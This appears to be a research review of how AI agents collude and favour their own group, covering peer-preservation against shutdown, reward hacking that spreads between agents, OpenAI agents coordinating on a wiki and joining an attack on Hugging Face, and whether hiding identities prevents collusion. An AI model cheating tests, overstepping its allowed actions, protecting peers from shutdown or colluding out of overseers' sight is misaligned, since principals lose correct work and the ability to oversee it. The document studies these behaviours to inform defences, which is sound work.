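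The wording of the prompts could also have shaped the result. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind found that models in earlier experiments resisted their own shutdown largely because the prompts stressed how important their goal was. When the researchers removed that language, the behavior almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The prompts did tell the model to keep working until it had no further actions to take, and that it needed no permission to finish the task. The follow-up includes runs without this passage, and runs that replace the fictional company with the model's real developer.

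A more basic limit of the original design, as evidence of in-group favoritism, is that by default it had no outsider to compare the peer with. The model and its peer belonged to the same family (for example, "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2"), so high rates of protection could reflect loyalty to the family, to AIs in general, or to anyone the model had worked with. The follow-up varies the peer's family, so a Gemini model may have a Claude, Llama or fictional peer. If models protected peers from every family equally, family would not be the cause. If they protected their own family more, it would still be unclear whether they valued the family or expected more from it.

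The comparison with humans matters most for oversight. Song told Kahn in April 2026 that her team had not yet studied whether models would do the same to save a person's job. The follow-up adds a scenario in which a model can save either its peer or a human partner's files. The peer and the human have the same trust score, 9.5, after the same number of games. Their equal records remove the most obvious difference in expected repayment, but the stakes are unequal, because the AI would lose its existence while the person would lose research data or personal documents. A model might therefore save the peer because it judged that loss to be greater. A fairer test would threaten an AI and a person with the same loss, such as removal from a project, and give each the same record of cooperation.

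## Agents acting together against instructions

When a model protects a peer from shutdown, one agent disobeys one instruction. A principal has more to lose when many agents break the same rule or cooperate on something nobody asked them to do. In 2026, cheating spread from agent to agent in a large set of experiments, and OpenAI's agents worked together on message boards that the company had never intended them to have.

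### A cheat that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

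Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, whose members could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

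These two figures may exaggerate a teammate's influence, because agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. A problem that tempted one agent probably tempted its teammates too. In a later experiment, Vaid prepared the record in advance and varied only the number of accepted cheats in it. The table shows how many agents then cheated.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
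|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example made a large difference to all three models. Luna often cheated even without one, probably because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and did not get the sentence.

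Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites a study by Hu, Ghahremani and others in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Whether copying explains it

One explanation Vaid offers for the copying is that language models readily adopt a solution they see in their input. No honest program passed, and the teammate's code gave the agent an example of a program that did. This would explain why rejecting a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents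 that then saw one of these cheats also cheated.

But copying can't explain why a sentence about acceptance made agents cheat when they had nothing to copy. Vaid also proposes that acceptance works as permission. Agents may also have treated it as information about what the user wanted. When the record included a note acknowledging the faulty test, GPT-4.1's rate of copying fell from 86% to 44%, but Luna's only from 95% to 81%.

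Teammates' opinions influenced agents less than they would have if agents simply followed the group. About as many agents cheated when the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat (53 of 84) as without the message (54 of 84). A warning from an honest teammate reduced the number to 18 of 84. In a further experiment, 20% cheated after a warning if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed that it had been accepted. The agents evidently gave more weight to what the grading system had accepted than to a teammate's advice.

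None of this requires expected repayment. A teammate gains nothing when another agent copies its code, and the agent that copies gets its reward from the test. Loyalty to the team is harder to rule out. All 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt. But in another experiment, crediting a snippet of code to an accepted teammate made no difference. Neither comparison included an outsider. Soffer and colleagues found that models followed wrong answers from their own color group much more often than those from the other group, so a rival team's cheat might spread less. Adding one condition to Vaid's design would be enough to test this.

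To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. On a second problem, cheating did not spread, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

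Each agent in these networks raised its own score, and the principal ended up with many programs that were wrong in the same way. The agents did not have to agree on anything or help one another for this to happen.

### Answers on a public wiki

Agents at OpenAI went further and helped one another directly. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors, collusion.wiki, 4 September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to look up facts online without writing anything there. They usually faced five questions in a row. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, and then as little as 65 seconds to answer a question. An answer that another agent had already found was therefore very useful.

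The agents began in late May by posting lists of helpful links. From 16 June they wrote to one another, asked for answers and pooled their results. Fortune (2026) reports that agents also exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while coordinating on one task about cancer statistics in Iowa.

The agents had no reliable way to check each other's identities. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the posts came from agents using 3,700 different self-chosen names. An agent could probably still recognize another by what it wrote about, since few other visitors to an almost abandoned wiki would create pages about the agents' test questions.

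It is harder to tell whether sharing was repaid. An agent that posted an answer it had already used got nothing immediately, but it might find another agent's answer to its next question. This resembles the generalized exchange in Yamagishi's theory. Sharing would also work if no agent expected anything back, because posting a used answer takes very little effort.

The wiki's edit history can't settle whether agents helped each other because they expected repayment, since agents that only read the pages left no edits. A researcher could still check the public posts to see whether agents that had contributed more got faster or fuller replies to their requests. If newcomers got equally good replies, help did not depend on past contributions. Von Arx and co-authors note that they could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki, and that the agents' private reasoning would reveal much more about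 their motives.

They believe that OpenAI discovered the wiki around 21 June, a day before the posts almost stopped. In September, Reuters reported that the company had not publicly explained how or why its agents used outside sites as message boards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, stresses that the assigned task was harmless, so agents can start cooperating this way even when nobody has asked them to do anything dangerous.

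### Giving up a task for the group

Researchers know more about the agents' thinking in the second incident because OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research visit and study the agents' private reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, covers about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

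The agents were taking a hacking test that required them to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. A method that worked for one might work for all, so even a selfish agent had a reason to join the search.

The agents named themselves, often after their tasks, and agents with the same task sought each other out. Anyone on the board could post under any name. After one agent accidentally posted as another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages. METR found, however, that one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

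Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk crashing or losing any chance of passing its own task in order to get information for the others. Coordinating agents appointed recruiters to find volunteers, who were usually agents with little of their computing budget left.

One agent, EARLY[big], still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it. Others urged it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another, KAM1196A, had promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A fellow agent replied that the result would save hundreds of others and asked it to honor its commitment. KAM1196A appears to have agreed, partly out of "fairness," but METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment. A third agent, 53927, volunteered for a test that might crash it, and its record ends right after the test.

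EARLY[big] and KAM1196A believed they had little to lose by making these sacrifices. Both had already seen the answer to their task by illegitimate means and believed the scoring system would disqualify them for it. In fact, OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting that answer. But an agent's beliefs are better evidence of its motive than what it actually gave up.

Agents with more to lose were sometimes less generous. Agent 49903, which first proposed one kind of experiment, later prepared to run a version of it at the end of its own task. It cancelled after deciding that the risk of failing was too high for so small a benefit.

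### Why the agents might have helped

Expected repayment doesn't explain the sacrifices well, because an agent whose run is about to end can't be repaid. The agents were more plausibly returning past favors, since they had been using the discoveries on the board for hours or days.

Expected repayment could still explain ordinary sharing. METR found explicit trades, such as two agents each offering to run the same process for the other, but these made up a very small minority of the messages. Their rarity is evidence against direct exchange but not against generalized exchange, which needs no bargaining. METR also noticed no agents trying to live off the work of others, although one might expect such attempts from agents interested only in their own score.

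METR had AI models classify why 100 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour of recruitment, allowing more than one motive per agent. The classifiers found that 97 wanted information about the scoring system or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' work, and 25 were following an assignment or a division of labor. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the collective or reciprocity. METR did not check the classifications in detail, and the last category doesn't separate agents that expected to be repaid from those that helped for other reasons.

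The agents also followed one another's example. One recognized that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. Such reasoning resembles the norm conformity that Chen described in arbitrary groups. Peer influence could also restrain agents. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

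i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) presents three hypotheses by Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Agents trained to be agreeable may give in to pressure from other agents. They may have absorbed examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice from human writing. Or developers may have trained them in groups that earned rewards together, so that losing one member could pay off for the rest. Pressure fits EARLY[big] and KAM1196A, but it does not explain agents that volunteered unprompted. In Vaid's experiments, too, a cheater's recommendation had no effect, although those agents ran on a different model.

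Training could have rewarded cooperation even if nobody designed it to. METR notes that OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and in its technical report on the incident, OpenAI also dates the first unexpected communication to that month. If agents that shared information scored higher, training would have strengthened the habit of sharing, whether or not any individual agent expected to be repaid.

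In June, an agent on the wiki noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and gave a backup page a name beginning with "ZZZ" so it would last longer. Many messages on the July board began with "zz," and Mowshowitz thinks the wiki explains why. The agent that started the conversation on the July board did not know of an earlier board, but its first message already had the prefix. It may have learned the habit in training, although "zz" is also an obvious way to put something at the end of a list.

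In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio treats the agents' coordination, like lying and cheating, as a case of misalignment, in which AI systems behave in unintended ways. He says the agents coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified. If these behaviors share a cause, agents may not need a separate social motive to cooperate, because an agent willing to cheat for a passing score will also work with others when that helps it cheat. METR's finding that nearly all the agents that joined wanted to learn about the scoring system supports this view. The agents that risked their own tasks are harder to explain this way, unless they really had given up on passing.

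### What the incidents can't separate

The table shows how well four explanations fit each case. "Shared reward" means the agents had the same goal and could reach it more easily together, or that training had rewarded the group's success.

| Case | Shared reward | Copying | Expected repayment | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaid's cheating agents | Not needed, since each could pass alone | Fits, but does not explain cheating with an empty record | Does not fit | Possible, but no outsiders for comparison |
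| Answers on the wiki | Fits | Fits, once the first agents had posted | Fits | Fits |
| Sharing on the July board | Fits | Fits | Fits, if any member might return the help | Fits |
| Risking one's own task | Fits only if agents valued the group's success | Fits partly, since others had volunteered | Fits poorly | Fits |

Vaid could rule out some explanations by changing one line of the record and leaving everything else the same. The incidents included no such comparison. Every agent on the July board could see that others were sharing, could hope for their help, wanted much the same result and knew it was among other AI agents. Any of these facts could have caused the cooperation.

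Comparing agents within the incident doesn't solve the problem. Recruiters preferred volunteers with little budget left, who had no time to be repaid but also had the least to lose. If such agents volunteered more often, it might be because repayment didn't matter to them or just because they had little to lose by helping. The sample is also selective, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and METR studied the ones that had found the board and used it. Agents that found it and left without posting might have had quite different attitudes toward their peers.

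An experimenter could recreate the board with harmless tasks and give each agent a finding that would help others but not itself. The experimenter would tell some agents that their run ends as soon as they post and others that it will continue, while keeping the effort of posting the same. If the agents share less when their run is about to end, they probably hope for something in return. The experimenter could also describe the readers as copies of the same model, as another company's agents or as people. An agent that helps out of loyalty to its group should share most with its own kind, even when its run is about to end and nobody can return the favor.

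## Would hiding group membership prevent collusion?

An operator could try to prevent collusion by hiding group membership from agents. Even if this worked perfectly, it would only stop agents from favoring members of their own group over outsiders. Agents that return favors to anyone, or that independently find the same way to cheat, can collude without knowing anything about groups.

### Four things to hide

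The table separates four kinds of information that an operator could withhold from agents.

| What the operator hides | Explanations under which favoritism should fall | What could keep favoritism going |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's group label | All of them | The partner's name, past behavior or writing style |
| The fact that partners can see the agent's own label | Expected repayment and reputation | Loyalty, or a habit of favoring members |
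| Stable names | Repayment and reputation, where they depend on knowing individuals | A visible group label |
| The shared record of past behavior | Norm conformity, and the return of past favors | The label alone, or norms learned in training |

If only the agent's own group is hidden from the candidates, the agent still knows theirs. More than half of people's favoritism probably survives in this condition, called unilateral knowledge. In Chen's experiments, agents' favoritism fell to about zero only when both the candidates' labels and their familiar names were hidden.

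### Removing names from a debate

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested what happens when the prompt doesn't show which agent gave each answer. They ran debates among five copies of a model. Each copy saw its own previous answer and one from a peer. When the two answers differed, they recorded whether the copy switched to the peer's answer or kept its own.

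With labels, Qwen-32B switched to the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements over medical questions and kept its own in 19%. Without labels, and with the answers in random order, it chose the peer's answer 51% of the time and its own 49%. Labels pushed agents toward the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, so most of these models deferred to others rather than favoring themselves.

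We would expect an even split from an agent that can't tell which answer was its own, since both came from copies of the same model. The result shows that the labels caused the deference, and that Qwen-32B either didn't recognize its earlier answer or ignored the fact that it was its own. It is weaker evidence about group favoritism, because the experiment had no second group. Anonymity also didn't always produce an even split. On school mathematics, Mistral-7B kept its own answer more often than it switched, by 30 percentage points with labels and 16 without them.

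Anonymity hardly changed how often the debates ended in the right answer. On the medical questions, Qwen-32B became 64% less likely to give up a correct answer for a peer's wrong one, but also 15% less likely to replace a wrong answer with a peer's correct one.

Labels also matter when agents grade one another. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents wrote questions, answered them and scored each other's answers, and showing the agents' identities measurably changed the scores. To remove this effect, an operator has to find every place where a name appears. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses two versions of anonymity. One removes model names only from what the debating agents read about their peers, while a fact-checking agent still reveals its own model. The other also removes the fact-checking agent's model name.

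### Recognizing a model by its writing

Removing names doesn't help if agents can recognize one another's writing. Models seemed barely able to do this in *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which asked ten models which of them had written a given text. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, when guessing would have given 10%. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025), however, reports that models could identify the family of a model they were dealing with, especially if it was their own, and that knowing a partner's identity could change how they behaved.

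Current models are much better at this. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (December 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave models a single story, news article or opinion piece, with no list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight developers, they were right at most 35% of the time. They usually mistook texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. A Claude agent that favored its own family might therefore also favor Kimi.

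Hiding whether a partner is an AI or a person is even harder. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of English texts written by people.

Recognizing code may be harder. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whether they had written a given short program. They averaged each model's accuracy on its own programs and on other models' programs, so a model could not score well just by always saying no. The results ranged from 49% to 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the models had to pick their own program from a pair, most chose the longer, better documented one. Claude Haiku was right 84% of the time when the other program came from DeepSeek, which writes shorter code, but only 32% when it came from GPT-5.

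Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and type annotations from the programs and gave the local variables neutral names. The programs still worked as well as before. When the researchers rechecked twelve of their results, ten fell to roughly chance. But a classifier trained on the code could still tell most pairs of authors apart, so the code evidently still contained clues that these models weren't using. A stronger model might learn to use them.

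The two studies' results are hard to compare because the code study used older models and a different kind of text. In both studies, researchers asked the models to identify the author, whereas an agent busy with a task may never consider who wrote a message. But the agent may also read many messages from the same partner, which would give it more evidence.

### How accurate recognition has to be

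This example shows how accurately agents must recognize group members for hiding labels to fail. Suppose that half of the agents belong to a group and that outsiders never collude. A member colludes only if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to do the same, the threshold from the earlier worked example. The operator hides all labels, but each agent can still tell members from outsiders with accuracy *a*.

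When an agent thinks it has met a fellow member, it is right with probability *a*, because half of all agents are members. A partner that is a member will collude only if it also recognizes the agent as a member, which again has probability *a*. The agent should therefore expect collusion with probability *a*².

| Accuracy of recognition (*a*) | Expected chance that the partner colludes (*a*²) | Does the agent collude? |
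|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 0.25 | No |
| 0.58 | 0.34 | No |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | No |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | Yes |

Hiding the labels prevents collusion when the accuracy *a* is below the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, and fails above that. In the code study, the best accuracy for models judging a single program was 0.58, well below the threshold. Models scored higher on some pairs of programs, mostly because they tended to choose the longer one. Desai and colleagues found 98% accuracy for prose, far above the threshold, but that figure doesn't count mistakes about other companies' models, such as taking Kimi for Claude.

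The calculation makes two assumptions that favor anonymity. The first is that the two agents' mistakes are unrelated, but if one agent recognizes another by their shared style, the other will probably recognize it too. If recognition were always mutual, the expected chance of collusion would be *a* instead of *a*², and hiding would fail at any accuracy above 0.5. The second is that half of the agents are outsiders. If every agent knows that all of them are copies of one model, hiding labels fails entirely.

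Anonymity is also less effective against agents that favor their group out of loyalty than against agents that expect repayment. A loyal agent only has to identify its partner correctly, while repayment also depends on the partner identifying the agent. If each identification is 70% accurate, the chance that both are correct is 49%, so an agent seeking repayment doesn't help. A loyal agent still has a 70% chance of helping a fellow member.

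### Copies that make the same choices

Copies of one model can also cooperate because they tend to make the same choices. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses focal points, which the economist Thomas Schelling described as options that stand out enough for people to settle on the same one without talking. For example, two strangers who have to find each other in a city might both go to the main station.

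Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, built a game in which copies of a model have to find such a point to cheat. Each copy takes the same four-question quiz and has two answers in its private notes. The prompt forbids sharing answers or using anyone else's. All the copies can edit a public wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can find another's answer only by typing the exact title the other posted it under. The copies are never told that the other players are copies.

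Copies of the same model still matched more often than different models did. Two copies of Qwen3-8B would choose the same title about 30% of the time and two copies of Gemma 3 27B about 64%, but one copy of each would do so only about 5% of the time. This doesn't require loyalty or trust, because copies with the same training and the same prompt tend to choose the same title.

Collusion also became more common as the number of copies grew. The researchers counted how often a copy that lacked an answer gave the right one after reading it on another copy's page. Across five models, this happened in 17% of cases with two copies and 56% with 128. Each additional copy that holds an answer adds another chance that it might be posted under the title where a copy without it will look. The researchers could predict a model's rate in groups of up to 16 from how it behaved in pairs, typically to within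 two percentage points.

Models differed widely. With 128 copies, the rate was 13% for Qwen3-32B and 93% for Gemma. In groups of 16, Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded with the rule in place but did so 55% of the time without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 almost never colluded, with or without the rule.

### Telling copies about one another

In other runs, Tan and colleagues added a sentence about who else was taking the quiz. One version mentioned "other instances of the same agent." The other used the phrase "copies of you" and explained that they had the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same instructions. The table shows how often Gemma colluded.

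| Number of copies | No mention of other copies | "Other instances of the same agent" | "Copies of you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.5% | 44.2% | 49.2% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 61.3% | 79.3% |
| 16 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 80.9% |
| 64 | 89.1% | 94.3% | 92.5% |

This is the closest thing to a direct test of hiding membership from AI agents. With four copies, not mentioning the others lowered collusion from 79% to 52%, but with 64 copies it made almost no difference. Even the drop with four copies may overstate the effect of a shared identity, because the two sentences about the other copies also said that others were taking the same quiz at the same time.

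A further experiment with pairs of Gemma copies tested why they share answers. Before the quiz, the researchers planted notes on the page where a copy was likely to read them. If copies share to return a favor, they should share most after reading an answer they needed. Copies that found no planted notes later posted their own answer 19% of the time. This rose to 42% after they read answers to a question they had needed help with, and to 65% after they read the same notes rewritten to be about a different state, which did not contain the answer they had needed.

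Tan and colleagues conclude that Gemma was following a norm. The notes showed that others posted answers there, whether or not doing so helped the reader. The wording also mattered, because the same answers written as bare numbers did not increase sharing. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, shared less after reading the answers it had needed (59%, compared with 80% when it found no planted notes). Neither explanation the researchers had considered in advance fits all of its results.

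The researchers also had three models rewrite the notes, to test whether agents respond more to text written by their own model. On average, they did not. Gemma's version increased sharing the most both among Gemma agents and among gpt-oss-120B agents, so its effect on Gemma agents doesn't show that they favor their own model.

### When people are unsure what others know

A dispute over a human experiment suggests that cooperation within a group can depend on public information. In the experiment, two people each choose an effort level between 110 and 170. Each receives the lower of the two levels, minus three quarters of their own. If both choose 170, each gets 42.5, and if both choose 110, each gets 27.5. If only one chooses 170 and the other chooses 110, the person who chose 170 loses 17.5. High effort therefore makes sense only for someone who is confident that their partner will choose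 it too.

A 2011 study at the University of Michigan found that people chose higher effort with members of their own group, but a later replication in Singapore found no significant difference. Chen, Chen and Riyanto (2020) noticed in *Best practices in replication* that the Singapore team had shown the rules of the game on each participant's screen without reading them aloud, so participants could not be sure that everyone else had received the same rules. The three economists combined both sets of data with new experiments, covering 696 people in total. When the experimenters read the rules aloud, effort was 18.45 points higher within groups than between them. When they did not, the difference was 6.72 points and not statistically significant.

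This comparison doesn't show what happens when group membership is hidden, because participants in both versions knew their partner's group and differed only in how certain they were about the rules. The evidence that this certainty changes the group effect is also mixed. At Nanyang Technological University, the only site where the same team ran both versions side by side, the group effect was 9.85 points when the rules were read aloud and 8.23 when they weren't.

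An operator could apply the idea by instructing each agent separately and announcing nothing to the whole group. This might make agents with different prompts less sure of one another. It would be harder to maintain that uncertainty among copies of a model that have good reason to assume they all received the same prompt.

### What anonymity costs

Agents can't hold one another accountable without knowing who did what. In Chen's experiments, when two members of their own group had repeatedly mistreated them, agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models later gave those members about 0 of 10 points. When a member was caught cheating, agents on 14 models almost always gave up a point to disavow that member. If agents were anonymous, they couldn't withhold points from members who had mistreated them, disavow cheaters, or reward outsiders for past generosity.

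Hiding group membership may also prevent cooperation that principals want. In the public goods experiment by Hu and colleagues, a steady decline in giving disappeared when each agent's contributions were shown. An agent that needs advice also benefits from knowing which colleague is the expert.

Choi and colleagues tested whether hiding names would lead to a loss of expertise by giving one agent the persona of a doctor and another that of a general assistant. Without names, agents adopted the answers of each about a third less often. But they had not favored the doctor even when names were shown, and the two personas were about equally accurate, so the test was unlikely to reveal a loss of expertise. The researchers accept that identity can be useful when it reflects real differences in skill.

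An operator can avoid some of these drawbacks by hiding identities from the agents but not from their overseers. Each agent would receive a new name for every task, and the operator would keep a private list of who had used which name. If a reviewer passed faulty work, the principal could still find out which agent was responsible. The operator could also give agents a short summary of a partner's record, such as how many of its past reviews had been correct, without revealing the partner's group or whom it had reviewed.

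Bai and colleagues argue that a model can't be accountable for text it doesn't recognize as its own. But an operator with a private list can trace the text whether or not the model recognizes it.

Even under this arrangement, an unusual record can identify an agent almost as well as a name. Agents that can write freely to one another can also create their own identities, as those on OpenAI's July message board did by choosing names and publishing cryptographic keys. And because agents could no longer avoid or punish those with bad records, the overseers would have to catch more of the misconduct themselves.

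### What to do about each cause

If agents collude because they expect to be repaid, an operator can make collusion less rewarding. In the worked example, two players who cooperated each gained the equivalent of 6 points. Suppose this cooperation is collusion, and occasional audits reduce that gain by half a point on average. Collusion is then worthwhile only if the partner's chance of colluding is above 67%, instead of 50%, and the recognition accuracy needed to defeat anonymity rises from 0.71 to about 0.82. If audits reduce the gain by a full point, collusion is never the better choice, however much the agents trust each other.

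The operator can also prevent repayment by never letting two agents review each other's work, and telling them this. Rewarding reviewers for the faults they find, rather than for the team's overall score, would discourage collusion even among agents that only share a goal. It might work less well on a loyal agent, which also values its partner's gains.

If agents copy what they see, their shared history matters more than their labels. The operator could clear shared pages between tasks so that agents don't copy a few early violations. In groups of 64, Gemma copies posted answers 38% of the time after reading a page with 16 to 31 notes, and 68% after one with 32 to 63. But clearing the pages would also remove good examples and warnings. In one of Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents nearly stopped a cheat from spreading.

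It may therefore be better to correct misconduct where other agents can see it. When the rest of a group excused a cheater in Chen's experiments, the share of agents that paid to disavow the cheater fell to 44% on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-4o and 8% on o3. But in Chen's betrayal experiment, a public reprimand from the group restored agents' favoritism toward their own group. Operators who want less favoritism might do better to issue the correction themselves, though Chen did not test this.

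If agents value their group, making them uncertain about what others know won't help much. The operator would have to hide the partner's group completely or avoid creating a group. That could mean not using team names and not telling agents that their colleagues are copies of them.

Mixing models is the natural remedy for copies that make the same choices. Suppose half the agents are Qwen3-8B and half are Gemma. A random pair will be both Qwen a quarter of the time, both Gemma a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. With Tan and colleagues' figures, the chance that the two choose the same title is ¼ × 0.30 + ¼ × 0.64 + ½ × 0.054, or about 0.26, compared with an average of 0.47 for the two models on their own.

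The benefit for actual collusion was smaller. Evenly mixed groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents colluded 15, 11 and 6 percentage points less than the average of the two unmixed groups. Copies of each model still found one another, so a mixed group behaved roughly like two smaller groups. An operator who mixes models should also hide the models' family names, because agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' experiments formed factions around visible names, even false ones.

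### The missing experiment

To choose among these remedies, an operator needs to know why agents collude. An experiment could identify the reason by independently varying whether the partner belongs to the agent's group, whether the partner knows the agent's group, and whether the partner can repay the agent.

A human participant would act as the principal, paying agents to review short programs and losing money whenever a faulty program passed. An agent would review an obviously faulty program, and the program's author would gain a point if it passed. In half the trials, the author would then review a faulty program written by the reviewer. In the other half, the author would make no further decisions and nobody else would learn what the reviewer had done. All the agents would be copies of one model, randomly sorted into groups named after colors, so that their writing could not reveal their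 group.

Before deciding, a random half of the agents would estimate how likely the author is to pass a faulty program in return. The experimenter would ask only half because the question could change the decision. Afterward, the experimenter would ask a separate question to check whether the agents had understood what the author knew.

Favoritism is the difference between how often agents pass faulty programs by members and by outsiders. The table shows where each explanation predicts it.

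| Explanation | Author knows the agent's group and can repay | Author knows but can't repay | Author doesn't know but can repay | Author doesn't know and can't repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected repayment, or a calculated concern for reputation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Protecting one's reputation out of habit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Social identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A norm of favoring one's group, learned in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
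| No motive related to groups | No | No | No | No |

If agents also value being recognized as members, favoritism should be weaker in the last two columns than in the first two, but it need not disappear. If they favor members because they expect repayment, favoritism should also rise and fall with the agents' estimates. It did not do so among people in the prisoner's dilemma study by Imada, Mifune and Shimizu.

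The last two group motives in the table, identity and a learned norm, predict the same pattern. The experimenter could separate them by adding a log in which members of the agent's group pass faulty programs by outsiders but report those by fellow members. If repayment is impossible, only an agent that copies its group should then favor outsiders.

The experiment would have to be large, which is easier with AI agents than with people. An experimenter would need roughly 800 decisions in each of the eight conditions, or 6,400 for each model, to detect a 10-point drop in favoritism four times out of five. Testing several versions of the prompt would require more.

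The experimenter should also report how many faulty programs pass in total. If the author can repay the agent but doesn't know the agent's group, the agent might pass faulty programs by members and outsiders equally often, hoping that any author will return the favor. Hiding membership would then end the favoritism, but the principal could lose as much money as before.
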